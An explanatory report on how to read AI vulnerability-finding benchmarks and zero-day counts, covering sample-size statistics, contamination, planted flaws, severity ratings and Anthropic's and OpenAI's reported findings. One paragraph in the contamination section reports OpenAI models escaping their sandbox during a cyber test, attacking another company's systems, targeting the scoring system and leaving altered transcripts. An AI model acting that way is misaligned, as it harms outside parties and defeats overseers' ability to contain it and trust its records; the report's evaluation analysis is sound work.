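A lead on a larger test set can still be due to chance. On CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.4 stopped the original crash on about 16 more of the 920 tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. If the two models had different outcomes on 100 tasks, GPT-5.4 would have succeeded on 58 of them and Gemini on 42, giving a *p* of about 0.13.

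### Counting a find if any run succeeds

Many testers run a model several times and count a flaw as found if any run finds it. A model with a 30% chance of finding a flaw in one run has a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance of finding it at least once in three runs, so this scoring rule alone can more than double the model's measured detection rate.

Mythos 5's 11 of 21 is a score of this kind. A single run would find 52% of the set if the model found all 11 bugs in every run, but only 17% on average if it found each bug in just one of the three runs. The published total is consistent with both.

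*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives results under two rules. The task was to produce a crashing input for each of 18 Firefox flaws whose fixes were already public, so it tests validation rather than discovery.

| Model | Succeeded in at least one of 3 trials | Succeeded in all of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 (78%) | 7 of 18 (39%) |
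| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 (61%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

On the lenient count, Mythos Preview leads by three flaws, which could easily be luck. The strict count shows a much bigger difference in reliability, but its rule is harsh. A model that succeeds 98% of the time would still have a nearly two-thirds chance of failing at least one of 50 trials. The average success rate per run is easier to interpret than either count.

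Counting a test case as solved when any of three runs succeeds is reasonable if the user will also run the tool three times, pay for all three runs and be able to recognise the correct report. The tester needs to state the number of runs and use the same number for each system being compared.

Repeated runs also don't enlarge the test set. Three runs on 21 bugs make 63 attempts, but a bug that is hard in one run is usually hard in the next. If Mythos 5 had succeeded in 33 of 63 attempts, treating the attempts as independent would give a confidence interval of 40% to 64%. The interval should be based on the 21 bugs instead, and for 11 out of 21 it is 32% to 72%.

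### Choosing the best configuration

Developers usually test several versions of a system, with different prompts, models and budgets, and often publish the best result, which is partly luck. Suppose ten configurations each have a true detection rate of 50%, and their results on 21 bugs vary independently. The average configuration will find 10.5 bugs, but the best of the ten will find about 14. A developer who publishes only that result will report a detection rate of about 67% instead of 50%.

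Real configurations of one model tend to find the same bugs, which reduces the inflation from choosing the best-scoring configuration but doesn't eliminate it. Confidence intervals and paired tests don't correct for this, because both assume that the choice of system didn't depend on the result. If Anthropic picked code review for its nine-model comparison because code review had done best on these bugs, Mythos 5's score of 11 is probably slightly too high. Comparing models creates a similar problem, since nine models make 36 pairs and one or two may look significantly different by chance.

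The usual remedy is to choose the configuration on one set of bugs and report its score on another, but splitting only 21 bugs leaves few in each set. An easier safeguard is to publish every configuration's score, as Walker did for the four prompts in the PrimeVul test.

### Bugs from the same program

The Wilson formula treats each flaw as independent evidence. But flaws in the same program share its build process, its file formats and often its harness, so a system that can handle one has a better chance with the rest. Of the 40 C flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang and colleagues list 12 in Wireshark, 6 in curl and 5 near-identical overflows in one shadowsocks-libev function. The other 17 come from nine projects.

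Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent flaws that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} \qquad m = \frac{\sum_j m_j^2}{n}$$

Here *m_j* is the number of flaws in project *j*, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a project are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different projects) to 1 (always the same). For the 40 C flaws, *m* is about 6.2. Nobody has published a value for *ρ*, but if it were 0.3, the 40 flaws would give about as much information as 16 independent ones. FuzzingBrain V2's interval would then widen from 77–96% to about 67–98%.

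A simpler check is to leave out the largest project, Wireshark. FuzzingBrain V2 found all 12 Wireshark flaws, so its rate on the rest is 24 of 28, or 86%. The overall rate therefore doesn't depend heavily on Wireshark, although the interval without it is wider, at 69% to 94%.

Anthropic's set is more concentrated, with 17 of its 21 bugs in SQLite and image-png. A model that was good at SQL could find several bugs for that reason alone, and a paired test would count each as separate evidence. SQLite supplied only nine bugs, so it can't explain the whole gap from 1 to 15. The gap is therefore convincing evidence of progress on bugs in these programs. It is weaker evidence about operating systems or web applications, which the set doesn't include. Counts of new finds can be concentrated too. Antipov reports that Claude found more than a hundred violations in Linux's eBPF verifier, a single component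 that checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

### Why researchers use small sets

Good test cases take a lot of work to make. For each one, someone must build the vulnerable and repaired versions, find an input that makes them behave differently and confirm that the difference comes from the intended flaw. The AI Cyber Challenge took two years and involved more than 100 organisations, but its final had only 63 scored flaws.

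Researchers often save money on large test sets by checking the labels less thoroughly, and label errors are then a bigger problem than sampling error. If a fifth of the labels in a set of 10,000 functions are wrong, the confidence interval will be very narrow, but the measured rate may be far from the true one. Researchers can also read every failure in a small set, rather than only a sample as in a set of thousands, and see whether the model misanalyzed the code, reached its spending limit or found a different bug.

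A small test set can reveal a large effect. Twenty-one bugs were enough to show that Mythos 5 does far better with code review, which found 11 of them blind, than with fuzzing, which found none (*p* = 0.001). A modest improvement would go undetected, because a gain of ten percentage points would separate two models on only about two of the 21 bugs. A paired test needs six differences, all in the same direction, to reach significance. A ten-point gain would be expected to produce that many with around 60 bugs, or more if some differences went the other way.

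Much of the remaining uncertainty could be reduced without adding a single bug, if developers published more about the tests they already run. A careful report on a small test would include:

- The count and its interval together with the scoring rule, such as "15 of 21 in at least one of three runs, 50% to 86%".
- The outcome of every run on every flaw, so that readers can calculate single-run rates and run paired tests against other systems.
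- The number of configurations the developers tried, and whether they chose among them using the same flaws.
- The number of flaws from each project, and the rate without the largest one.
- The date each flaw became public, the training cut-off of each model, and the score without any flaws that the model could describe from memory.
- The number of wrong submissions.

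## Where test vulnerabilities come from

To calculate a detection rate, testers need flaws whose locations are known. They can collect flaws found in the past, plant new ones, port a known mistake from one program to another, or use flaws disclosed after the model's training ended. The choice affects how the rate should be interpreted, because a model may have read about an old flaw, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than a real one.

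| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Historical flaws | Real and plentiful | The model may have read about the flaw or its repair |
| Planted flaws | New, in places the tester knows exactly | May look artificial, and the clean original is often public |
| Ported flaws | A real programmer's mistake in a place no advisory describes | The model may recognise the pattern |
| Newly disclosed flaws | Real, and too recent for the training data | Scarce, and soon out of date |

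### How answers reach a model

A test is contaminated when its answers appear in a model's training data. When maintainers fix a vulnerability in open-source software, they publish the fixed code, often with an advisory that names the faulty function. A model trained on this material may report the flaw from memory, without analysing the code. Korda and Evron cite a study of software-engineering benchmarks in which pass rates were up to 4.9 times higher on leaked samples than on others.

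Keeping a test set secret prevents only some of this. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five types of contamination. Applied to vulnerabilities, they are:

- **Direct:** the training data included the test cases themselves.
- **Derivative:** the test was secret, but the advisory behind it was public.
- **Temporal:** the test asks whether an old version of a program is safe, and the model has read what later went wrong with it.
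- **Distributional:** the flaw is new, but it follows such a common pattern that the model can answer without analysing the code.
- **Acquired:** the model finds the answer during the test, for example on the web.

Keeping a test set secret prevents only direct contamination. Angulo and colleagues call derivative contamination endemic in fields such as cybersecurity, where experts must document the facts publicly before anyone can build a test from them.

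Acquired contamination depends on how a tester runs the test. Projects usually come with a history of every change, and if that history includes the repair, an agent can read it. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can judge if a known flaw in a software component is exploitable, removed the history and ran each agent in an isolated container. It left web access on because its own experts had written the answers and had not published them.

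Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during a cyber capability test and attacked another company's systems. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the models were targeting the scoring system. The investigators also found altered transcripts, so reading an agent's transcript isn't always enough to rule out cheating. Angulo and colleagues want testers to report contamination separately for every run.

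### Checking for memorised answers

AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of contamination. One method is to ask for the answer without showing the code, as Anthropic did with its 21 logic bugs. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of agents that filter out a static analyser's false alarms, describes three checks:

- The researchers gave three models only the names of test cases from the OWASP Benchmark, a public test set, and asked which cases were vulnerable. The models were right 50% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing.
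- They searched 15,636 agent transcripts for phrases such as "I've seen this before" and found no admission of having seen the test.
- They ran an agent on five C and C++ projects with flaws introduced 10 to 12 months after the model's training ended. It scored 95.5% on F1.

The first two checks are weak. A model may recognise the code even if it doesn't connect a name such as "BenchmarkTest00171" with an answer, and it can use what it has memorised without mentioning it. The third check is much better evidence that the agent can do the task on new code, but it can't show how much memorisation contributed to the OWASP scores, because the new projects differ from that benchmark in language and difficulty.

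Another way to check for contamination is to compare a model's scores on flaws from before and after its training cut-off. In *SEC-bench* (2025), GPT-4o repaired 6.7% more of the newer flaws, while a Claude Haiku model repaired 6.7% fewer. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) cites SEC-bench and CyberGym as finding no statistical difference between the two periods, and infers that contamination has a limited effect on similar tests. But a small sample can hide a real difference, and if the newer flaws are easier, a model that had memorised the older ones could score the same on both.

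Comparing two models with different training cut-offs would address the difficulty problem. Suppose the newer model leads by 10 percentage points on flaws disclosed after both cut-offs, but by 30 points on flaws that only it could have read about. Memorization would then be a likely explanation for the extra 20 points.

Testers can also prepare for contamination. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) recommends adding unique strings, called canaries, to a benchmark's files. A model that can reproduce a canary has probably trained on the file that contains it. The paper also suggests generating new user names, passwords and file paths for each run. Neither measure helps if the model learned about the flaw from an advisory, which contains no canary.

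### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge wrote most of their 63 flaws by hand to avoid contamination, basing them on historical vulnerabilities. They also included a few real zero-days they came across while preparing the contest.

Some of the planted flaws were visibly artificial. Zhang and colleagues describe several as backdoors in the style of capture-the-flag contests, which are security games where players search for a hidden string called a flag. Three of these, in curl, systemd and the Java library Commons Compress, had a "flag" string as a label, and a programmer could fix them by deleting the added code. An agent that noticed the label would know where to look but would still need an input that triggered the backdoor. Plain fuzzing missed at least two of the three, so the label may have helped with two of the 22 finds that best show what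 language models added to the contest.

Publishing the challenges also put the answers online. Zhang and colleagues ran their repair experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet partly because its training data ended in October 2024, well before the final. The training data of later models may include the altered code, the repairs, the teams' accounts and Zhang and colleagues' descriptions of individual flaws. If a model from late 2026 finds 60 of the 63 flaws, it may be better than the 2025 systems, or it may have been trained on the answers. The organisers could have kept some flaws back for later tests, but the public set would have been smaller.

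### When the original code is available

Even a newly planted flaw can be easy to find if the original program is public, because comparing the two versions line by line reveals every change. In *AttackonCTF*, Rostami, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in HackTheSilicon, a series of contests they help organise. The organisers plant flaws in the code that describes an open-source chip design. Contestants have to submit a technical report on each flaw, so that spotting a changed line isn't enough. However, a language model can write a convincing report from the changed lines alone.

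Rostami and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 50 flaws from three 2025 contests, all planted in OpenTitan, a design for a security chip. They built four detectors:

- One received only a list of differences between the original and altered code. It found 83.3% of the flaws.
- Another received the altered code and could retrieve similar code from the project's repository. It found 75.0%.
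- A third could also retrieve records of past changes, and found 77.1%.
- The last could retrieve code and descriptions of common hardware weaknesses, and also found 77.1%.

The researchers then had a language model disguise the code by renaming signals, reorganising the logic and adding harmless changes. A checking tool tested whether the circuit still behaved the same way. The researchers then tested two of the detectors on the disguised code.

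| Detector | Detection rate, before | Detection rate, fully disguised | Precision, before | Precision, fully disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of differences | 83.3% | 54.3% | 67.2% | 15.5% |
| Code and weakness descriptions | 77.1% | 48.9% | 69.2% | 15.3% |

Precision fell much further than the detection rate. Judging from the percentages, false alarms rose from about 20 to more than 140 for the detector given only differences. Disguising just 10% of the code cut precision by about half.

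Rostami and colleagues conclude that the detectors were comparing versions of the code rather than analysing its security. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The detector that received a list of differences had little else to work with, and adding harmless differences to its list was bound to cause false alarms. The disguise also removed informative names and scattered clues that a careful human analyst would have used. A more direct test would give a model the altered code without the disguise and without access to the original. If its detection rate stayed near 77%, the comparison explanation would be wrong.

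The result is still a good reason to distrust high scores on planted flaws when the original code is available, because a company looking for unknown flaws in its own product has no clean copy to compare it with.

### VulnLLM-R and familiar software

Removing the original from the test environment may not be enough, because a model may remember it. Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, found signs of this in a test on five projects that DARPA had altered for the AI Cyber Challenge. The test compared a small model they had trained to detect vulnerabilities, with seven billion parameters, against OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four of the projects (FreeRDP, libexif, Tika and ZooKeeper) were released after all the models' training cut-offs. The fifth was the popular web server Nginx.

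The two commercial models found flaws in Nginx that VulnLLM-R missed. Some of these flaws depended on how distant parts of the program register and later process request headers. The commercial models seemed to account for this without being given the relevant code. Nie and colleagues suspect that the models had learned about Nginx in training.

Whether a model's prior knowledge of the code makes the test unfair depends on what the score is meant to measure. Angulo and colleagues count prior knowledge as contamination only if it lets a model succeed without using the ability the tester claims to measure. Someone who wants to search Nginx for vulnerabilities benefits from a model that already knows Nginx, but its score on Nginx would be a poor guide to how well it can search a company's private code.

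The scoring rule was also generous, counting a flaw as found if the system flagged any function that the official repair changed. In FreeRDP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions, or 55%. If a repair changed two functions, a program that flagged 55% of functions at random would find the flaw 80% of the time. The small model came close to the commercial models' detection rate with fewer false alarms, which is more impressive than the detection rate alone.

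### Whether planted flaws predict performance on real ones

Researchers who study fuzzing have more experience with planted flaws. Many used LAVA, a tool that adds flaws to a program automatically. It looks for bytes in an input file that the program reads but barely uses, then inserts code that corrupts memory if those bytes have a particular value. If the value is four bytes long, a random guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching it.

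Fuzzers could soon get past this check. They can split it into four one-byte checks and solve them one at a time, which takes at most 1,024 attempts because each byte has 256 possible values. They can also collect the constants that appear in the program and try them all. *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019) reports that techniques following a simple pattern could find every flaw in LAVA-M, the best-known set made with the tool.

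In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues tested eight fuzzers on programs with planted flaws, using more than 80 years of processor time. Three of the programs (file, SQLite and tcpdump) also contained a total of 50 known real vulnerabilities. In altered versions of these three, the fuzzers together found 390 of 440 planted flaws and none of the 50 real ones.

Bundt and colleagues think the location of the flaws may explain the difference. LAVA has to run the program on a sample input to find usable bytes, so it plants flaws in code that ordinary inputs already reach. The real flaws were further from the paths those inputs take. A later version of LAVA made its flaws harder to trigger, for example by requiring three input values to satisfy *xy* − *z* = *C*, but they remained easier to find than the real ones.

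A tool's detection rate on planted flaws can therefore be far higher than its rate on real ones. Planted flaws might still rank tools in the right order, but we can't tell from this experiment, because every fuzzer scored zero on the real flaws. The gap may also differ for language models, which can use clues that fuzzers can't, such as odd variable names. Korda and Evron cite work in which detection accuracy averaged 10.5% higher on Juliet's artificial programs than on real-world datasets. The AI Cyber Challenge's flaws were probably more realistic than LAVA's, because people wrote them with real vulnerabilities in mind, but plain fuzzing still found most of the ones in C.

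### Ported flaws

Porting, a compromise between collecting old flaws and inventing new ones, means recreating a programmer's real mistake in another program that does a similar job. For example, GraphicsMagick's animation reader lacked a length check, so a tester could remove the equivalent check from a different image library. A model's training data may describe the GraphicsMagick flaw, but there is no advisory for it in the second library. ZeroDayBench uses 22 ported flaws and gives models five different amounts of information about them. The AI Cyber Challenge's organisers similarly modelled most of its flaws on historical ones.

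The tester has to check that the ported mistake is still harmful. If the second library rejects short chunks before they reach the altered function, the change is harmless and a model is right to ignore it. A model can also still recognise a famous pattern without working out whether it is dangerous in its new surroundings, and it can still compare the altered library with the public original. Disguising the rest of the code, as Rostami and colleagues did, would make that comparison harder.

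### Newly disclosed flaws and N-Day-Bench

The fourth approach is to use real flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Winfunc Research's N-Day-Bench does this with a new set every month. According to AI Beat (2026), each run scans 1,000 advisories from GitHub's database and keeps those that meet its quality criteria, which only 47 did in April 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, GLM-5.1 80.1, Claude Opus 4.6 just under 80, Kimi K2.5 77.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.5.

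Because the cases come from ordinary advisories, they include common flaws such as SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. But AI Beat points out that a filter that rejects 95% of advisories may favour certain types of flaw or project. The April run also did not measure false alarms, because it never gave the models safe code. The benchmark's creator promised to add a false-alarm measure.

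If the scores were simple detection rates, the 95% interval around a score of 80% on 47 cases would run from about 67% to 89%, which includes the scores of all five models. The monthly renewal should help as results accumulate, but a higher score in May than in April could just mean that May's flaws were easier to detect. To measure progress, the tester would have to run old and new models on the same month's set.

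After mufeedvh (2026) posted *N-Day-Bench* on the discussion site Hacker News, its scoring also drew criticism from a reader who had examined the published transcripts for one case. GPT-5.4 had failed to find the file named in its instructions, stopped after nine steps and was graded "missed". According to the reader, Claude Opus 4.6 had not found the file either but was graded "excellent". The reader suspected a fault in the test software and said they would not trust the leaderboard.

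One bad case doesn't invalidate the other 46, but if the score is an average over all cases, it can change the score by about two points, and GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.6 were only 0.2 points apart. The mistake also shows that using fresh flaws doesn't prevent bad grading. Requiring an input that triggers the flaw would have caught the mistake, at least for flaws that cause a crash. Publishing the transcripts was good practice, since nobody outside could have spotted the problem without them.

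An advisory's date is also an imperfect guide to what a model could have learned in training. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* points out that choosing flaws by their CVE date assumes nobody published research or an exploit earlier. Maintainers may also publish the repaired code weeks before the advisory. The vulnerable program may be years old, so a model can be as familiar with it as o3 seemed to be with Nginx. *Sifting the Noise* was stricter and also required the commits that introduced the flaws to be newer than the training data.

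### Flaws that nobody has found

Historical and newly disclosed sets are both biased toward flaws that are easy to find, because they contain only flaws that somebody has already found.

Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, and people have found 40 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones. A tester builds a test set from those 45. A new system that finds 90% of easy flaws and 10% of hard ones will detect, on average, 81% of the flaws in this set, 50% of all 100 flaws, and only about 25% of the 55 that nobody has found yet. The last figure matters most to someone who wants to find new vulnerabilities, but a test built from known flaws cannot measure it.

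Bundt and colleagues note that known flaws may also favour tools that resemble the ones that found them. For example, CyberGym's flaws all came from fuzzing, so a system that is good at finding login bypasses gets no credit for it there. As AI systems find more of the disclosed vulnerabilities, new test sets will contain more flaws that language models are good at finding. Correcting for this would require knowing which tool found each flaw, but most CVE entries don't include that information.

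Planted flaws avoid this particular bias because nobody has to discover them first. Their difficulty depends instead on what the organisers thought of planting.

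## What counts as a confirmed zero-day

Besides detection rates, developers report how many zero-days a model has found, which depends on how much checking they require before counting a flaw. As of 22 May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which 27 had a CVE number.

### Four meanings of "zero-day"

The name refers to the number of days that maintainers have had to repair a flaw. People now use it for at least four different things:

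- A flaw that the maintainers did not know about when somebody found it.
- A flaw that has no patch yet, whether or not the maintainers know about it.
- A flaw that attackers used before a patch existed, which is the usual meaning in news about break-ins.
- A test setting in which a model gets no description of a known flaw. CVE-Bench, a benchmark built from web-application flaws in the CVE catalogue, has a "zero-day" setting of this kind and a "one-day" setting that includes the description.

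Only the first meaning involves a discovery. Every flaw in CVE-Bench was public before the benchmark existed, so a model that succeeds in its zero-day setting has found nothing new. A flaw can also stop being a zero-day in one sense and remain one in another, because it may stay unpatched for months after a finder reports it to the maintainers.

Zero-day discoveries are attractive evidence because they seem to avoid contamination. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, argue that a model cannot have memorised a flaw nobody knew about. They turned to zero-days partly for this reason and partly because the model had nearly reached the maximum score on their older benchmarks. The argument is mostly right, but a flaw that is new to the maintainers may not be new to everyone. Somebody may have described the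 symptom in a forum or fixed a copy of the code in another project. A new flaw can also follow a familiar pattern.

### From a candidate to an advisory

One of Mythos Preview's best-known finds was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. When computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver can report which ranges of bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. An attacker could report a start about two billion bytes away from the real data. The arithmetic then overflowed, and two contradictory conditions both appeared true. The system deleted the only entry in the list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

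The model's suspicion about this code was only a candidate. Seven steps separate a suspicion from a flaw whose existence and importance everyone accepts.

| Step | Who performs it | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The model | Some code looks wrong | The flaw may be imaginary |
| Reproducible trigger | The model or its developer | The program misbehaves as described | An attacker may be unable to supply the input |
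| Independent review | Outside security engineers | People other than the finder think it is real | Somebody may already have reported it |
| Acknowledgement | The maintainers | They have responded to the report | They may not agree with it |
| Fix | The maintainers | They thought the code worth changing | It may be an ordinary bug |
| Advisory or CVE | The maintainers or a body that issues CVE numbers | A public record exists | Projects have different rules for issuing one |
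| Agreed severity | Maintainers and independent scorers | How much harm an attacker could do | Installations differ |

Vulnerabilities don't always go through these steps in order, and many skip some. A maintainer may fix a flaw without replying to the report, or publish an advisory before the fix is ready.

Carlini and colleagues had Claude Mythos Preview rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and then assigned an agent to each file, starting with the most promising. Each agent tested suspected bugs on the running program. Another copy of the model then read each report and judged whether the bug was "real and interesting". This last check removes trivial findings, but it isn't independent, because the same model may repeat its own mistake.

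Anthropic pays six outside security firms to independently reproduce each finding, judge whether it is real and rate its severity. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme run with Trail of Bits, similarly has security engineers review AI findings before maintainers receive them. The reviewers work for the AI developer, but they have a professional reputation to protect and did not write the reports.

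A finding can pass review and still not be a zero-day. Even a careful reviewer often cannot tell whether a flaw is new, because only the maintainers can see other people's unpublished reports. Anthropic's count of true positives therefore includes real bugs that somebody else had already reported. It also includes bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code rarely runs.

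Acknowledgement is weaker evidence than the term suggests, because Anthropic counts a finding as acknowledged once a maintainer has responded to the report, presumably even if the response is a rejection. Curl's maintainers rejected four Mythos Preview reports, of which three were false and one described an ordinary bug, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

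A fix is better evidence because maintainers rarely spend time fixing code that works. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of true positives. But maintainers also fix ordinary bugs, as Mozilla did with most of the 112 Firefox reports. They may also delete flawed code instead of repairing it. In 2026 the Linux kernel's maintainers deleted a batch of old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an obsolete kind of telephone line. The deleted code had contained dozens of catalogued flaws (TechSpot, 2026).

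### CVE numbers as a measure

Projects use different rules for issuing CVE numbers. The Linux kernel's maintainers have issued their own since 2024. They normally wait until a fix exists, and they give a number to almost any fix that might affect security, because nearly any kernel bug could turn out to be exploitable. A kernel CVE is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could have used the bug, though it is good evidence that the maintainers fixed one.

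TechSpot reports about 500 CVEs for each kernel release from 6.9 to 6.19, around 1,000 from 7.0 onward, and more than 1,500 for 7.2. AI tools found most of the recent ones. The vast majority are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and features. The increase shows that people are finding and fixing far more bugs, but it does not mean the kernel is three times as dangerous.

Other maintainers fix flaws and publish nothing. In May, the open-source security project Openwall (2026) reproduced the dashboard text, which reported that 88 of Anthropic's 97 patched findings had a CVE or a GitHub Security Advisory, a notice that projects can publish on the code-hosting site GitHub.

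Adding up identifiers can also count a flaw twice. Anthropic's November total of 733 combines 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories, and a finding can have both. A flaw in Wireshark's handling of encrypted connections appears in both lists. One FreeBSD finding has two CVE numbers because it combines two errors in different parts of the kernel. So 733 is an upper limit on the number of findings with an identifier.

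Attributing CVEs to a particular system is harder still. In April 2026, VulnCheck found 75 CVE entries that mentioned Anthropic. Forty credited its researchers, and only one explicitly credited Project Glasswing, the programme through which selected partners used Mythos Preview. A search of the catalogue for the programme's name would have missed nearly everything it had found. The single credit is not evidence that the programme had found little, because most of the flaws it found had not yet been made public.

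### Anthropic's findings, stage by stage

The May figures in the table come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* and CyberScoop's *Anthropic: Mythos finds more than 10,000 software flaws in first month*. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard and cover all Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
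| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Upheld by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| CVE numbers | 27 | 230 |

A row can include findings that are not in the row above it. In May, more than two thirds of the reported findings had skipped outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Only about 470 of the 1,726 upheld findings had been reported to a maintainer. A meaningful patch rate therefore divides the number of patches by the number of findings reported, not the number upheld. That rate was 6% in May, when there were 97 patches, and 12% in November.

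Neither rate measures how many of the reports are correct. Maintainers had received some of the reports only a few weeks earlier, and a low rate could mean that they disagreed, were busy, or found the fix difficult. The share of reports with a response fell from 91% to 71% over the same period, which is consistent with maintainers being unable to keep up.

The most quoted figure, that 90.8% of findings were valid, covers only the 1,900 candidates that outside firms had reviewed, or 8% of all 23,019. These were not a random sample, because Anthropic sent out the more severe findings first. If they had been, the true share of valid findings among all candidates would almost certainly be between 89% and 92%. The model rated 6,202 candidates, 27% of the total, high or critical. By CyberScoop's account, Anthropic and the outside firms had together reviewed 1,752 findings with those ratings, so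 severe findings probably made up most of the reviewed group. Very little was known about the 73% of candidates with lower ratings.

Severe findings may be more or less accurate than the rest. Many are memory errors, which a sanitizer can confirm, and the model may have tested them more thoroughly. But a mistake about who controls an input can make harmless code look critical, so the severe findings may include more exaggerated reports. Without a random sample, the May figures establish only that between 7% and 99% of the candidates were valid, depending on how many of the unreviewed ones were real.

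Later counts reduce this doubt somewhat. Between May and November the number of reviewed findings rose by 4,476 and the number upheld rose by 4,283, or 96% of the increase. If Anthropic had sent out the best findings first, one would expect the rate to fall as reviewers worked further through the list, but it did not. The comparison is rough, because newer models had added findings and Anthropic had revised its totals. A firm could run a cleaner check by reviewing only 200 unreviewed candidates chosen at random. If the true rate were near 90%, the result would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

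Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, checked the dashboard against Anthropic's public ledger, a list of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. About five months into the project the ledger had 2,736 entries:

- 2,096 reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed
- 245 withdrawn
- 202 fixed
- 191 not yet reported
- 2 marked as duplicates

Garrity doubts Anthropic's true-positive rate, which was 91.4% at the time, because more findings were withdrawn or duplicated than fixed. That comparison is unfair, since withdrawing a report takes minutes and fixing a flaw can take months. The share of entries withdrawn, 9%, is more useful. Anthropic had reported or intended to report these findings, so some errors or duplicates apparently got through the earlier checks.

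Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, while the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. He suspects careless record-keeping, though Anthropic might have kept some fixed flaws under their old status until it was ready to publish the details.

Eighteen of the findings whose details were public had been patched before Anthropic reported them. Whether they count as zero-days depends on whether the test is applied when Claude found the flaw or when Anthropic reported it. If the maintainers did not know of a flaw when Claude found it, the finding was new, but it was useless to them by the time it was reported. As more people search the same code with similar tools, reporting delays of a few months will lead to more duplicate findings.

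### Severity ratings

Counting zero-days as "critical" also implies that they could do great harm. Most projects rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. A flaw scores higher if an attacker can use it over the network, without an account, to take full control. Scores of 9 or more are Critical, 7 to 8.9 High, 4 to 6.9 Medium, and lower scores Low.

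How closely Claude's severity ratings match human ones depends a great deal on who the humans are. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had chosen the same level as Claude for 89% of 198 findings, and were within one level for 98%. From this they projected that Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical flaws. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings rated high or critical, and a little over 62% kept a rating in that range. Maintainers were stricter. By Garrity's count, among findings that both rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and maintainers called 51.3% high or critical.

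Help Net Security, using figures compiled by the security company Echo, compares the ratings for the 27 flaws that had CVE numbers in May.

| Severity | Mythos Preview's rating | Maintainers' and independent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Only one of the model's eight Critical ratings held up. Across all 27 ratings, the model set 13 too high and one too low. The low one was for a flaw in jq, a tool for processing data files. With only eight Critical ratings, the 95% interval for the share that hold up is wide, from 2% to 47%, but even 47% would be poor.

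Part of the problem is that critical findings are rare, and rarity contributes to false alarms in the same way. Suppose that only 2 of 102 findings are truly critical, and that a model rates both Critical but also gives that rating to 10 of the other 100. If it rates the rest correctly, it is correct on about 90% of the findings, but on only 2 of the 12 it rates Critical. A model can therefore agree with reviewers most of the time and still be unreliable about the most serious category. Rarity can't be the whole explanation here, because about half of the 27 ratings were wrong.

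The other part is missing information. Mythos Preview rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running business processes, as Critical because an attacker could interfere with other users' processes. The maintainers scored it 2.3, or Low, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only processes whose identity they knew. In MinIO, a data-storage server, the model rated a flaw Critical, an outside firm rated it High, and the maintainers rated it Medium because an attack required an existing administrator token and allowed only reading. Both flaws were real, but the model misjudged how people install the software and who holds its credentials, which is hard to see in source code.

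Maintainers may also rate severity wrongly, perhaps by underrating flaws that would embarrass them, so an independent score is a useful check. The US National Vulnerability Database used to add scores and other details to most new CVE entries. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, it now does so only for the highest-risk ones because submissions have risen sharply. For many new flaws, only the finder and the maintainers are likely to provide ratings.

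### OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a search of the Linux kernel for flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer (local privilege escalation). The company reported 948 such flaws from a single run. The most detailed public breakdown is *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (gagarin0, 2026), a summary on a Russian Linux site.

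OpenAI divided the work among several kinds of agent:

1. Scout agents picked 5,034 places in the code that seemed worth examining. They covered 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel.
2. Analyst agents read this code and reported 2,308 possible vulnerabilities.
3. Triage agents tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer, and succeeded with 1,724.
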